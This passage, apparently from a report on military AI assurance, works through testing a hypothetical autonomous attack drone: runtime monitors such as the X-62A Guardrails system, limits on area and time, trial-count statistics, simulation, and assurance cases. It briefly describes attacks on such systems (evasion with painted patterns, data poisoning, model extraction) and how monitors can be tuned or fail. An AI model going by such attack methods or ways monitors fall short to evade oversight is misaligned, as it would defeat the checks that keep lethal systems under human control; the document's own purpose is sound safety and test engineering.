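The drone's model card might state that the software needs a vehicle to be at least 40 pixels long in the picture. That figure is no use to an operator, but the system card could convert it into a maximum flying height for the drone's own camera, and add that vibration at full speed blurs the picture.

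A third document, the *concept of employment*, describes how a force plans to use a system. The Department of Defense wants the testers of AI-enabled systems to share their findings with the people who write it as well as with the engineers. If testers discover the problem with tractors, the engineers can retrain the software, or the concept of employment can rule out ploughed fields. The second option is faster and cheaper, but it works only if somebody on the commander's staff knows which fields are ploughed.

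Outsiders may not be able to judge fully how British project teams are supposed to handle all this. The ministry has published its directive, but the accompanying guidance is not available to the general public, according to an undated web page produced with Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory.

Commanders also have general guides, including Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026), in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, who set out to explain how AI works, where it adds value and what risks it brings. A guide of that kind can prepare commanders to ask good questions, but the answers depend on the particular system. For the drone, they could fit on one page:

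- This statement covers software version 4.2, tested from June to August, and no other version.
- The drone may attack armoured vehicles over dry open country, in clear air or haze, with the camera at 35 degrees or steeper.
- In these conditions it finds about nine in ten armoured vehicles. If it finds none, do not assume that the area is clear.
- It misidentifies about one harmless vehicle in 1,000. Do not use it to attack where you expect more than 40 harmless vehicles for each armoured one.
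- It mistakes tractors on ploughed land for armoured vehicles, and makes more mistakes in towns. It misses many vehicles under nets in haze.
- Nobody has tested it over snow. Tests with jammed satellite navigation took place only in simulation.
- If the radio link fails, it will go on attacking unless you select "search only" before launch.
- The operator should call off an attack if the ground around the vehicle looks freshly turned, or if the video freezes.
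- The page ends with the name of the officer who accepted the remaining risk, and a telephone number for questions about conditions not listed.

Nearly every line refers to something a commander or operator can see, count or ask about. A line such as "do not use below a confidence score of 0.85" would be more precise but much less helpful, because nobody planning an attack knows what scores the software will produce. However, the page leaves out how uncertain the rates are. "One in 1,000" could be based on 50,000 test vehicles or on 2,000, so a careful version would give a range.

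### Limits on area, time and target

The drone may be able to cross a limit by itself even when people have been told about it, so the UK Ministry of Defence requires measures that constrain a system's behaviour, such as limits on area, time and function. The drone could have a boundary around its search square, a deadline for attacks, and an instruction to attack only armoured vehicles.

These limits differ in strength. The limits on area and time need only simple code to compare the drone's position with a map and its clock with a deadline, and an engineer can check that code line by line. The restriction to armoured vehicles depends on the recognition software, so it can't guard against that software's errors. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the restriction permits the attack. A stronger restriction would use separate information, for example by blocking every attack over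 farmland and towns marked on the map, whatever the software identifies.

Even the boundary becomes less reliable if the enemy jams satellite navigation, because the drone then has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows as it flies. If the error could reach 500 metres by the end of the flight, the army would have to move the boundary in by 500 metres on every side, leaving 81 of the original 100 square kilometres.

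### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some limits depend on what the drone encounters rather than where or when it operates. It may meet snow, or a kind of vehicle missing from its training pictures, and a neural network will usually score these like any other input. The ministry requires teams to define and demonstrate an appropriate response to reasonably foreseeable inputs outside the intended design. It accepts that teams are unlikely to think of every such input.

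Engineers can add a detector that measures how much each picture differs from the training pictures. A very simple detector would use only brightness. If the training pictures had an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 15, a snow scene with a brightness of 210 would be six standard deviations above average, and a detector set to warn at three would flag it. The Department of Defense lists this measure, the z-score, among the methods for finding outliers in test data. Snow on a dull afternoon might have an ordinary brightness and go undetected, so practical detectors compare many features at once.

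Such a detector can miss an unfamiliar picture or wrongly warn about a familiar one. If it catches 90% of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly warns about 5% of familiar ones, and 20 pictures in every 1,000 are unfamiliar, then for every 1,000 pictures it will give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, and miss two unfamiliar pictures. Only 27% of its warnings will be correct, and an operator who has dismissed the first dozen may not look carefully at the next. Engineers can reduce false warnings by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more unfamiliar pictures. The ministry's directive does not set an acceptable rate for either mistake.

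The drone's mistake with the tractors is its worst, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs could fail to catch it, because a ploughed field closely resembles the churned-up army ranges in the training pictures. The detector could also miss a good decoy, which is built to look familiar.

### Runtime monitors and the X-62A

A *runtime monitor* watches a system in use and issues a warning, restricts the system or stops it when a limit is reached. In the version that aerospace engineers call *runtime assurance*, a complex controller flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks its behavior. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor hands control to a backup that engineers have verified. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the complex controller could be a neural network or a human being, since the monitor does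 not depend on how the controller makes decisions. The paper calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly.

F-16 fighters already have a monitor of this sort, which uses no machine learning. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

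The best-known test of the idea with AI at the controls used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the U.S. Air Force modified for experiments. According to The Air Current, its system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. As the aircraft nears one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Air Force left this system unchanged when it installed AI in 2022. The chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the AI pilots "completely unproven robots", yet the Air Force could rate every test flight as low risk.

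In 2023 the AI flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024) reported for the Air Force, in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is encouraging about the AI, but it does not show how often the automatic trips activated. An AI that stays within its limits also does little to test a monitor. For an earlier planned flight test, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) proposed testing the monitor with a scripted controller as well as the neural network, so that engineers could trigger the monitor deliberately.

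Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did the provoking with a human pilot. Their monitor, called Guardrails, flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Instead of cutting the pilot off at a limit, it gradually mixes in a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It works in three steps:

1. It predicts where the aircraft would go if the backup turn began immediately.
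2. It finds the smallest margin, *h*, between that predicted path and any limit. If *h* is above zero, the aircraft still has a safe way out.
3. It gives the backup a weight of λ = e^(−β*h*) and the pilot a weight of 1 − λ, where β is a constant that the engineers choose.

With β set to 1, a margin of 3 gives the backup a weight of 5%, so the pilot hardly notices it. At a margin of 0.7 the two have about equal weight, and at zero the backup has full control.

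Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and on the permitted side of a boundary on the map. It did exceed its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the weights shifted. The monitor also began to act relatively far from the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the programmed limits covered.

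Singletary and colleagues' mathematical proof that the aircraft will stay within its limits applies to a simplified aircraft, a single point flying in still air. The real jet's strong performance is good evidence that this simplification was reasonable for these manoeuvres, but weaker evidence about AI, since a person was flying. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already tested a related monitor with a neural network in control. The monitor kept the aircraft within its collision and boundary limits, but only in simulation and after the researchers had tuned its settings.

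Only some of this would carry over to the drone. A monitor could keep it in its square, above a minimum height and away from the town, because instruments can measure position and height. But no instrument measures whether a vehicle is a school bus, so a monitor could check the drone's identification only by making a second one, which would need its own tests and have its own error rates. The Department of Defense describes defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge, even for engineering limits. Gradual blending would not help with the decision to attack either, because the drone has only one warhead and cannot partly use it.

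Monitors also have drawbacks. They add code that somebody has to verify and use computing power the drone may need for other things. A monitor that steps in too early can ruin the mission, and crews may look for ways to switch it off. For this reason, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* lists "nuisance freedom" among the desirable properties.

### Stopping or carrying on

Once the drone reaches a limit, it has to do something. The UK Ministry of Defence asks teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe", meaning go to a harmless state, or "fail operational", meaning keep working in some form. Which state is harmless depends on the machine. A driverless lorry can usually pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying. A drone can hold its fire, but if a ship's defensive gun does so while a missile is coming in, the crew may be killed.

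The drone's most likely limit is the loss of its radio link. Requiring it to stop whenever the link fails would protect civilians, but would also let the enemy defeat every drone with a cheap jammer. If the drone keeps attacking without the link, nobody can correct its mistakes.

How much accuracy is lost when the drone carries on without its link depends on what the operator was contributing. Suppose the operator, watching the video, catches half of the false identifications and never calls off a correct attack. That doubles the drone's multiplier over dry open country from 900 to 1,800, so under supervision it can meet the 95% threshold with up to about 95 harmless vehicles for each armoured one. Without the link, the limit goes back to 47. A square with one armoured vehicle and 70 harmless ones is therefore inside the envelope when the drone takes off and outside it as soon as the jamming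 starts. Each mode needs its own envelope, and the commander should check the square against the envelope for the mode that the enemy can force on the drone.

As a middle course, the drone could lose its permission to attack but continue to search, record what it finds, and send the pictures when the link returns or when it gets home. This seems the best default over roads and villages, where an uncorrected mistake is likely and may kill a family. Over an empty plain, if an armoured column is approaching friendly troops, a commander might reasonably let the drone continue to attack until its deadline. The commander has to make that choice before launch, because nobody can change the setting once the link is lost.

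## How much confidence testing can give

The figures on the commander's page come from *test and evaluation*, which means gathering data on a system's behaviour under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria. How far the commander can trust the figures depends on how many vehicles the testers used and whether they varied the terrain and weather.

### Developmental and operational testing

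*Developmental testing* checks whether a system can meet its design requirements, according to a report by the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon. For the drone, engineers might park 500 vehicles on a range, fly over them at set heights and count the mistakes. Because they can repeat a flight while changing only the camera angle, they can find where performance drops and often why. But nobody is trying to hide the vehicles, and the engineers at the screen know the drone far better than the soldiers who will use it.

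*Operational testing* has those soldiers use the system. U.S. law, as reproduced in PolicyRisk, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. Such a test might reveal that crews forget to select "search only" before launch. It is a poor way to measure a low error rate, because trials are so expensive that few are run. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes this as a trade-off in which the most accurate tests cover few situations, while methods that cover huge numbers of situations do so by simplifying them.

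The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives operational testers guidance on AI. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers to check the finished model. The testers must also hold an *independent test dataset*, which the developers never see and which includes unfamiliar examples. Without it, if developers kept adjusting a drone's software until it scored well on known pictures, testers might not discover that it had improved only on those pictures.

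Testers must also evaluate the model inside the complete system, because a model that did well on a laboratory computer may do worse after engineers compress it to fit a drone's small processor. The manual also requires testers to assess how well users can predict the system's actions and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to react.

The manual does not cover generative AI, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. Until then, the manual has no procedure for testing the language-model agents that the Pentagon wants to use in battle management.

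### Which American documents are current

The manual was still in force in July 2026, when *DoW Issuances*, the official list of rules from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), showed it with no changes and no expiry date. The manual was issued under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), which took over the rules on operational testing from an older instruction, 5000.89. The older instruction still governs developmental testing, and the department issued a manual on cyber testing under it in February 2026.

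The two guidebooks on developmental testing, one for AI-enabled systems (February 2025) and one for autonomous systems (September 2025), are advisory. As of June 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no replacement for the guidebook on AI-enabled systems. The department expects to update the one on autonomous systems fairly often.

All of this may change soon. As of March 2026, the department planned to revise its weapons test policies by the end of the year, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

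### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the testers show the drone *n* harmless vehicles and it misidentifies none of them. If its true error rate is *p*, and one result does not affect another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long clean run is unlikely when *p* is high, so the testers can look for the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

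The top of that fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small rates the bottom is close to −*p*, so after *n* clean trials the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The 95% describes the test, not the drone, and means that a drone whose true error rate was above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run.

For a rate of 1 in 100, the exact formula gives 299 clean trials, and for 1 in 1,000 it gives 2,995. If the drone makes a mistake, the testers need a longer run to support the same claim:

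| Mistakes allowed | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a drone ten times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 97% |

The last column is a reason not to choose the shortest test. A drone that misidentifies only one vehicle in 1,000 would still fail the 299-trial test about a quarter of the time by chance. Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 299 trials, see one mistake and continue to 473, a drone with a true error rate of 1 in 100 gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. The Department of Defense recommends sequential testing, in which earlier results shape later tests, but the statistics have to account for this from the start.

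These totals apply to one set of conditions. If the army wants to show a rate below 1 in 100 separately for twelve combinations of terrain and weather, it needs 12 × 299 = 3,588 clean trials. A drone whose true rate was exactly 1 in 100 in all twelve would still have a 46% chance of passing at least one of the tests. To be 95% sure of all twelve claims together, the army would need 546 clean trials in each combination, or 6,552 in total.

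The same reasoning applies to the rate of one mistake in 1,000 on the commander's page. After two mistakes among 2,000 harmless vehicles, the upper bound is about 3.1 per 1,000. At that rate, the drone meets the 95% threshold for an attack only if there are at most 15 harmless vehicles for each armoured one, rather than 47. With 50 mistakes among 50,000 vehicles, the bound is about 1.3 per 1,000 and the limit is 37. The page's limit of 40 is therefore slightly too high even with the larger test.

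### Two published results

Real weapons often get far fewer trials than this. The AARGM-ER is an American missile that homes in on radars. In fiscal year 2025, testers tried it three times against simulated air defences at the China Lake range in California, and it succeeded once, according to FlightGlobal. That result gives a 95% range for the true success rate of about 1% to 91%. Each failure gave the engineers something to investigate, but three trials are too few to establish how often the missile works. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, does not expect to start its formal operational testing until after the missile reaches initial operational capability, when the first units can use it.

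A record with no failures can also be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In June 2025 the U.S. Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. DOT&E reported that all 14 guided accurately and worked as intended, then took the bomb off its oversight list, according to *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Based on those 14 drops alone, the upper bound on the failure rate is 19%, and a bomb that failed one time in six would have had an 8% chance of the same record. DOT&E presumably had earlier trials to rely on as well, but the strikes were combat missions against a few similar targets and weren't designed to test the bomb across its range of uses.

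Both are conventional weapons. The drone needs more trials than either because its performance depends on mud, haze and the local tractors as well as on whether its parts work. Outsiders may find it harder to check such records in future. The watchdog group POGO reported in August 2026 that links to DOT&E's annual reports had disappeared from the office's website, although the reports were still there. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure.

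### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes independent trials, which field tests rarely provide. Suppose the drone makes 30 flights and sees 100 harmless vehicles on each, without a mistake. If those 3,000 trials were independent, they would be enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. But vehicles on the same flight share the same light, ground and camera settings, so if the software gets one right, it will probably get the others right too. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of vehicles per flight and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, so the 3,000 trials count as about 144 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 2%. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a run without mistakes, because every result is the same, so they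 have to use other tests in which the drone made mistakes.

The trials also have to resemble the drone's use in the field. No number of flights over dry pasture would reveal the mistake with tractors on ploughed land. The choice of what to measure can also mislead. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. The drone could identify every vehicle correctly and still be useless if its pictures reached the operator 20 seconds late.

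An enemy who learns what the drone misses can also make a rare weakness common. If one type of netting hid vehicles completely, but only one test vehicle in 500 had it, the weakness would hardly affect the test score. Once the enemy noticed which vehicles survived, they might put that netting on every vehicle within a month.

If engineers retrain the drone's software to stop it attacking tractors, the new model may make new mistakes. The Department of Defense warns in the manual that even training twice on the same data can produce different models. Testers can rerun old tests to look for new faults, a practice called *regression testing*. This is quick with recorded pictures but slower with flights. If the army released an update every month and wanted to show from new trials alone that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 100 clean trials a day.

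### Designed experiments and prior evidence

Testers can learn more from each flight by planning which conditions to combine. Suppose they want to know how haze, nets and a shallow camera angle each affect the drone's chance of finding a vehicle, and want to compare 160 flights with each condition against 160 without it. Changing one condition at a time would take a baseline group and three others, or 640 flights. In a *designed experiment*, they fly each of the eight combinations 40 times, or 320 flights in all. Half of those flights have haze and half do not, and the same is true for nets and camera angle, so each comparison is still 160 against 160, with the same precision. They can also measure the combined effect of haze and nets, which changing one condition at a time would miss.

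Spreading trials over several conditions works well for measuring frequent effects, but much less well for rare mistakes. If testers spread 299 error-free trials over twelve conditions, they can support a claim about the average across all twelve. But each condition gets only about 25 trials, too few to rule out an error rate of up to 11% in that condition. To claim more, testers have to assume that similar conditions produce similar results. That assumption is usually safe for an engine, but less so for learned software, where a small change in the input can cause an error.

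*Bayesian statistics* can also reduce the number of new trials needed by letting testers use what they already know. If they start by treating every error rate as equally likely, they need 298 trials without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. Suppose the previous version of the software had 200 error-free trials. If the testers count those in full, they need only 98 new ones. If they count them at half weight, they need 198.

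Choosing the weight is difficult, and a project that is short of time has an incentive to choose a high one. Sometimes the right weight is zero. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in February 2025 that Boeing had flown prototypes of the T-7A training aircraft for hundreds of hours. The Pentagon's top test official said that none of those hours could help assess the aircraft's effectiveness or suitability, because its design had changed so much since.

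### Simulation and its validation

A simulator can fly the drone day and night without using up warheads. The Department of Defense's September guidebook describes simulations that could run faster than real time and examine trillions of scenarios. Live testing can't cover nearly as many, and DOT&E acknowledges that range safety, security, cost and logistics all constrain it. Simulation is also the only sensible way to study some situations, such as a drone losing control above a crowd.

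But a million clean simulated flights prove only that the drone rarely fails in the simulator. Suppose the testers run each scenario in the simulator and could also fly it for real. If the real flight fails, either the simulated flight failed too or the two disagreed. Therefore:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of disagreement

If a system completes a million simulated flights without a failure, the upper bound on its simulated failure rate is about three in a million. Suppose the army then picks 60 of those scenarios at random and flies them for real, and every result matches the simulation. By the rule of three, real and simulated results could still disagree in as many as 5% of scenarios. The bound on real failures is therefore also about 5%, the same as the 60 real flights would give without the simulation.

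To learn more from the simulator, the testers need a separate reason to trust it. They have one for the drone's flight path, because engineers understand aerodynamics well and can check the equations, but they mostly lack one for the recognition software, because nobody knows in advance which details of a picture affect its output. Live data usually cover only a small part of the conditions in a simulation. The Department of Defense admits that its methods cannot validate a simulator for conditions without live data where the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. It also wants the simulation to run the drone's actual software, on its intended processor and with realistic timing, because any substitute could miss important faults.

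Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If the drone attacks a simulated bus, testers can park a real one in the same position and see what happens. The September guidebook describes a cycle in which large batches of simulations identify the most informative conditions and a few realistic tests check them. If the results disagree, engineers correct the simulator and run the batch again. According to the U.S. Code as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count as the operational testing that the law requires.

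### Adversarial testing

Random trials find rare weaknesses slowly. If one harmless vehicle in 5,000 has some feature that makes the drone attack it, testers need about 15,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A few soldiers with paint, netting and heaters might find it in an afternoon, because they can guess what would confuse a camera. In *adversarial testing*, people or software deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. The test pilot who kept pushing the X-62A against its floor was doing much the same thing.

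The Department of Defense's manual requires survivability and lethality tests of AI-enabled systems to include four kinds of attack. Evasion means deceiving the finished system, for instance with a painted pattern. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that developers or testers use. Interrogation means querying the model, and extraction means pulling information out of it. Testers can't do all the work for the drone on a range, because an enemy might have done the damage years before the first flight by placing a few hundred false pictures in a public collection.

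These tests do not produce an error rate. If a team beats the drone in one attempt out of 200, that does not mean it will fail once in 200 flights, because the team chose the attempts and the enemy will use the one that worked. If the team never beats the drone, the result mostly shows how good the team was, and a determined enemy has more time and more captured drones to practise on. The September guidebook warns that assumptions about the adversary may not represent real threats. A test report is much more useful if it lists who attacked the system, for how long, and how much they knew about it.

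### Formal proof

Engineers can prove some properties mathematically instead of relying on trials. *Formal methods* analyse a program's logic and can prove that it has an exactly stated property for every permitted input, including inputs no tester would think of. The drone's boundary code is a good candidate because the program is short and its rule is precise: "Never allow an attack when the estimated position is outside the square". A proof that the code follows this rule would give more confidence than any number of test flights, although it would not show that the estimated position was right.

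Proofs about neural networks are harder. One tool, Neurify, verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is large enough for some safety-critical uses, according to the Department of Defense. But image-recognition networks may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and other proof methods have scaled poorly to larger networks. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding errors can build up.

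A more fundamental obstacle is that proving the drone identifies only armoured vehicles would require a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show one. Nobody can write that definition, which is why the army needed software that learns from pictures. Researchers can prove narrower statements, such as that a slight change in brightness will not alter the software's answer for a particular picture. Such a proof is useful, but it does not help if the original answer was wrong.

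### Whether testing can rule out rare, grave failures

The strongest argument against relying on tests is the number of trials required. To show that the drone makes some disastrous mistake less than once in a million trials, the army would need about three million trials without that mistake, and the software would change long before it finished. The Department of Defense similarly says in the September guidebook that an autonomous system may face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, and that many of the gravest failures are very rare. The objection is that if testing can't show such failures are rare enough, good test results give no reason to trust the system with force.

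The usual reply is that the army can limit where the drone goes and add something to catch its mistakes, so it doesn't have to show that the drone is safe everywhere and by itself. Limiting where the drone goes does reduce the testing needed. If the commander will use the drone in only two of the twelve conditions, the army needs 598 clean trials instead of 3,588 to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 in each, provided that the drone stays within those two.

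Monitoring can save far more trials. Suppose the army wants the drone to attack fewer than one harmless vehicle in 100,000. Showing this directly would take nearly 300,000 clean trials. Instead, the engineers add a heat sensor with its own software, which can veto an attack. The army then needs to show that the camera software misidentifies fewer than one vehicle in 1,000 (2,995 clean trials) and that the heat sensor lets through fewer than one in 100 of the camera's mistakes (299 clean trials). Multiplying the two rates gives one in 100,000, after 3,294 trials in total. The combined confidence is somewhat lower, at least 90% instead of 95%, but that seems a small loss for so many fewer trials.

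But the 299 trials have to use vehicles that the camera software misidentifies, because the veto matters only for those. Tractors on ploughed land are easy to supply, and the drone misidentifies one in five of them, so about 1,500 tractors would be enough, but they would show only that the heat sensor catches mistakes about tractors. Mistakes that nobody has discovered yet occur with fewer than one in 1,000 vehicles, so finding 299 of them would take at least 299,000 vehicles, which is the scale of testing the testers were trying to avoid. They could avoid it only by assuming that the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons, but a burnt-out bus with a hot engine might fool both.

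The reply works best for failures that engineers can define exactly and catch with simple code, such as leaving the square or attacking after the deadline. For these, the Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the complex software if a validated runtime monitor is on board. For misidentification, the reply reduces the burden of proof only as far as the army can justify treating the safeguards as independent. Trials alone can't supply that justification, so it belongs in an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim.

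Testing can also continue after fielding, as the department recommends, with data logging and teams that keep attacking the system. If the drone makes 50 searches over farmland and passes 20 harmless vehicles in each, a record of attacking none of those 1,000 vehicles would add to the evidence. But errors are harder to detect in the field than on a test range, where somebody knows what every vehicle was. After an attack in enemy territory, there may be only a burning wreck and a few seconds of video, and a crew that accepted the drone's identification at the time may well record a strike on a bus as a success.

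Learning from use also means that people die if the flaw is serious, and how many die depends partly on how quickly the army expands its use of the drone. If it launches 500 drones on the first day, all of them may make the same mistake before anyone has reviewed a recording. If it launches ten and checks the results, a flaw that affects half of all flights will almost certainly appear. Ten clean flights would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the army should not launch the remaining 490 all at once.

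## Assurance cases: from test results to claims about use in the field

Suppose the drone misidentified 50 of the 50,000 harmless vehicles it passed in tests over dry open country. Those results come from one version of the software and one type of camera, on ranges the testers chose, in the weather they had at the time. As Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, such evidence supports a claim about the system in use only as far as each of these conditions matches the field. If the army has since fitted a cheaper camera, or the commander wants to fly in November rain, someone has to explain why the test results still apply. The testers couldn't include that explanation in their report because they wrote it before anyone knew where the drone would be used.

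Engineers write such reasons down in an *assurance case*, so that other people can check them.

### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case has three parts. A *claim* is a statement that must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use, such as "the drone attacks nothing outside its square". *Evidence* is anything observed or proved that bears on the claim, such as a test result or a mathematical proof. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including why results from a test range should hold over a farm.

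Nobody has a basis for confidence without evidence, and testers who work without claims collect data that meet a process requirement but don't inform anyone's judgment. A missing argument is harder to notice than missing evidence or claims, because a file with a claim and many test results looks complete. Richard and colleagues worry about missing arguments most with AI agents, whose behaviour can change between the test and the field.

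An argument also rests on assumptions. Under the international standard on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an argument is valid only if the truth of its premises guarantees its conclusion, according to slides by NCC Group (2026), a cybersecurity company. That sounds too strict for a drone, and *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) accepts that an assurance case gives only defeasible reasons, which new information can overturn. The two views fit together if the case includes each doubt as an assumption. For example, "The drone made few mistakes on the range, so it will make few over the farm" is not valid without the added premise that the farm resembles the range in everything that affects the software. Stating that premise lets a reader see what to doubt.

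Assurance cases come from safety engineering. A *safety case* is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Industries such as nuclear power, defence and car-making have used safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt them formally. In the 1990s the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation, which lets engineers draw a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

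British defence projects often split a safety case into requirements, design and operation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) predicts that autonomy will strain all three. It may be hard to state the requirements in a form that anyone can show the system has met, or to find strong enough support for the design. In operation, the usual safeguards may depend on an operator who is no longer there. Updates may also arrive faster than the people who review and sign off designs are used to.

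### A case for the drone

The army would like to claim that the drone attacks only armoured vehicles inside its assigned area. The word "only" has to go, because the tests recorded 50 mistakes. The army could instead try to show that at least 95% of the vehicles the drone attacks will be armoured and inside the area. It might support this with four smaller claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that links them |
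|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks nothing outside its square | A proof that the code blocks attacks when the drone's estimated position is outside a boundary 500 metres within the square; simulations in which jamming causes position errors of less than 500 metres | A drone inside the boundary attacks only vehicles inside the square |
| Over dry open country, it finds nine in ten armoured vehicles and misidentifies at most 1.3 harmless ones per 1,000 | Test flights, including 50 mistakes among 50,000 harmless vehicles | Today's vehicles, ground and weather resemble those in the tests, and the test results were independent of one another |
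| The square holds at most 37 harmless vehicles for each armoured one | A count by the intelligence staff from this morning's pictures | The same vehicles will be there when the drone arrives |
| The drone that takes off matches the one in the tests | A check of the software version and camera before launch | Nothing else that affects performance has changed |

The limit of 37 follows, as before, from the 95% target and the upper bound of 1.3 mistakes per 1,000. The calculation excludes the operator's chance to call off an attack, because the enemy may jam the link.

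Doubts about the sub-claims add up. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of the four, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20% (4 × 5%), which would leave them only 80% sure that all four are true. To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole case, they would need to be nearly 99% sure of each sub-claim.

### Two defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason why an argument may fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, *unless* it meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Adding "unless" to each row of the army's table is a good way to look for defeaters.

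**The drone can attack a vehicle outside its square only if its camera sees past the edge.** The proof is correct about the drone's own position, but the drone attacks vehicles ahead of it. At a height of 700 metres, with the camera at its shallowest permitted angle of 35 degrees, the camera points at ground 700 / tan 35°, or 1,000 metres, ahead. A drone at its boundary could therefore attack a vehicle half a kilometre outside the square, even with perfect navigation.

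The army could move the boundary in by another kilometre, but that would leave only 49 of the original 100 square kilometres. A better option would be to have the code check the vehicle's position instead of the drone's. On flat ground, an error of one degree in the camera angle shifts the vehicle's calculated position by less than 40 metres. A margin of 540 metres would therefore cover both errors and leave about 80 square kilometres. The engineers would then need a new proof, and tests of how accurately the drone measures the angle. They would also have to show that the change had not affected the recognition software, because if it had, the 50,000 results would no longer apply.

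**The square holds at most 37 harmless vehicles for each armoured one, unless the armoured vehicle has driven away.** If it has, every vehicle the drone attacks will be harmless, however good the software is. Suppose the staff think there is an 80% chance that the vehicle they saw this morning is still there. The square then holds 0.8 armoured vehicles on average, and the limit falls from 37 harmless vehicles to about 30. If the chance is 50%, the limit falls to 18, and even farmland with 20 harmless vehicles exceeds it.

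The claim that the army can still defend is much narrower. With the new boundary code, over flat, dry, open country, at least 95% of the vehicles the drone attacks will be armoured and inside the square, provided that:

- the camera and recognition software are the ones that the testers used;
- the staff put the chance that an armoured vehicle is still there at 80% or more;
- the square holds no more than 30 harmless vehicles.

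The army should also keep a record of the defeaters. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for such records, including who raised the problem, which version of the system it affects, what risk remains after the fix and what should reopen the question. They also want to preserve rejected challenges. If reviewers had dismissed the camera problem because the drone then flew at only 200 metres, a unit that later raised the height to 700 metres would need to know that. They have tried the records on two case studies but have not yet tested whether the records help other people find or fix more problems.

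### The April 2025 framework for American defence AI

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (April 2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose a process for building such cases and keeping them valid. Most of the team works in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but their proposal is not binding.

They give every system the same top claim, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. This covers more than the army's claim about the drone, because a drone that never attacked anything would never attack a tractor but would also fail to achieve its intended outcome.

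The framework also brings together reviews that separate offices now carry out. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Each may approve its own part without asking whether an enemy could use a misleading pattern to make the robot move dangerously. The process has three phases:

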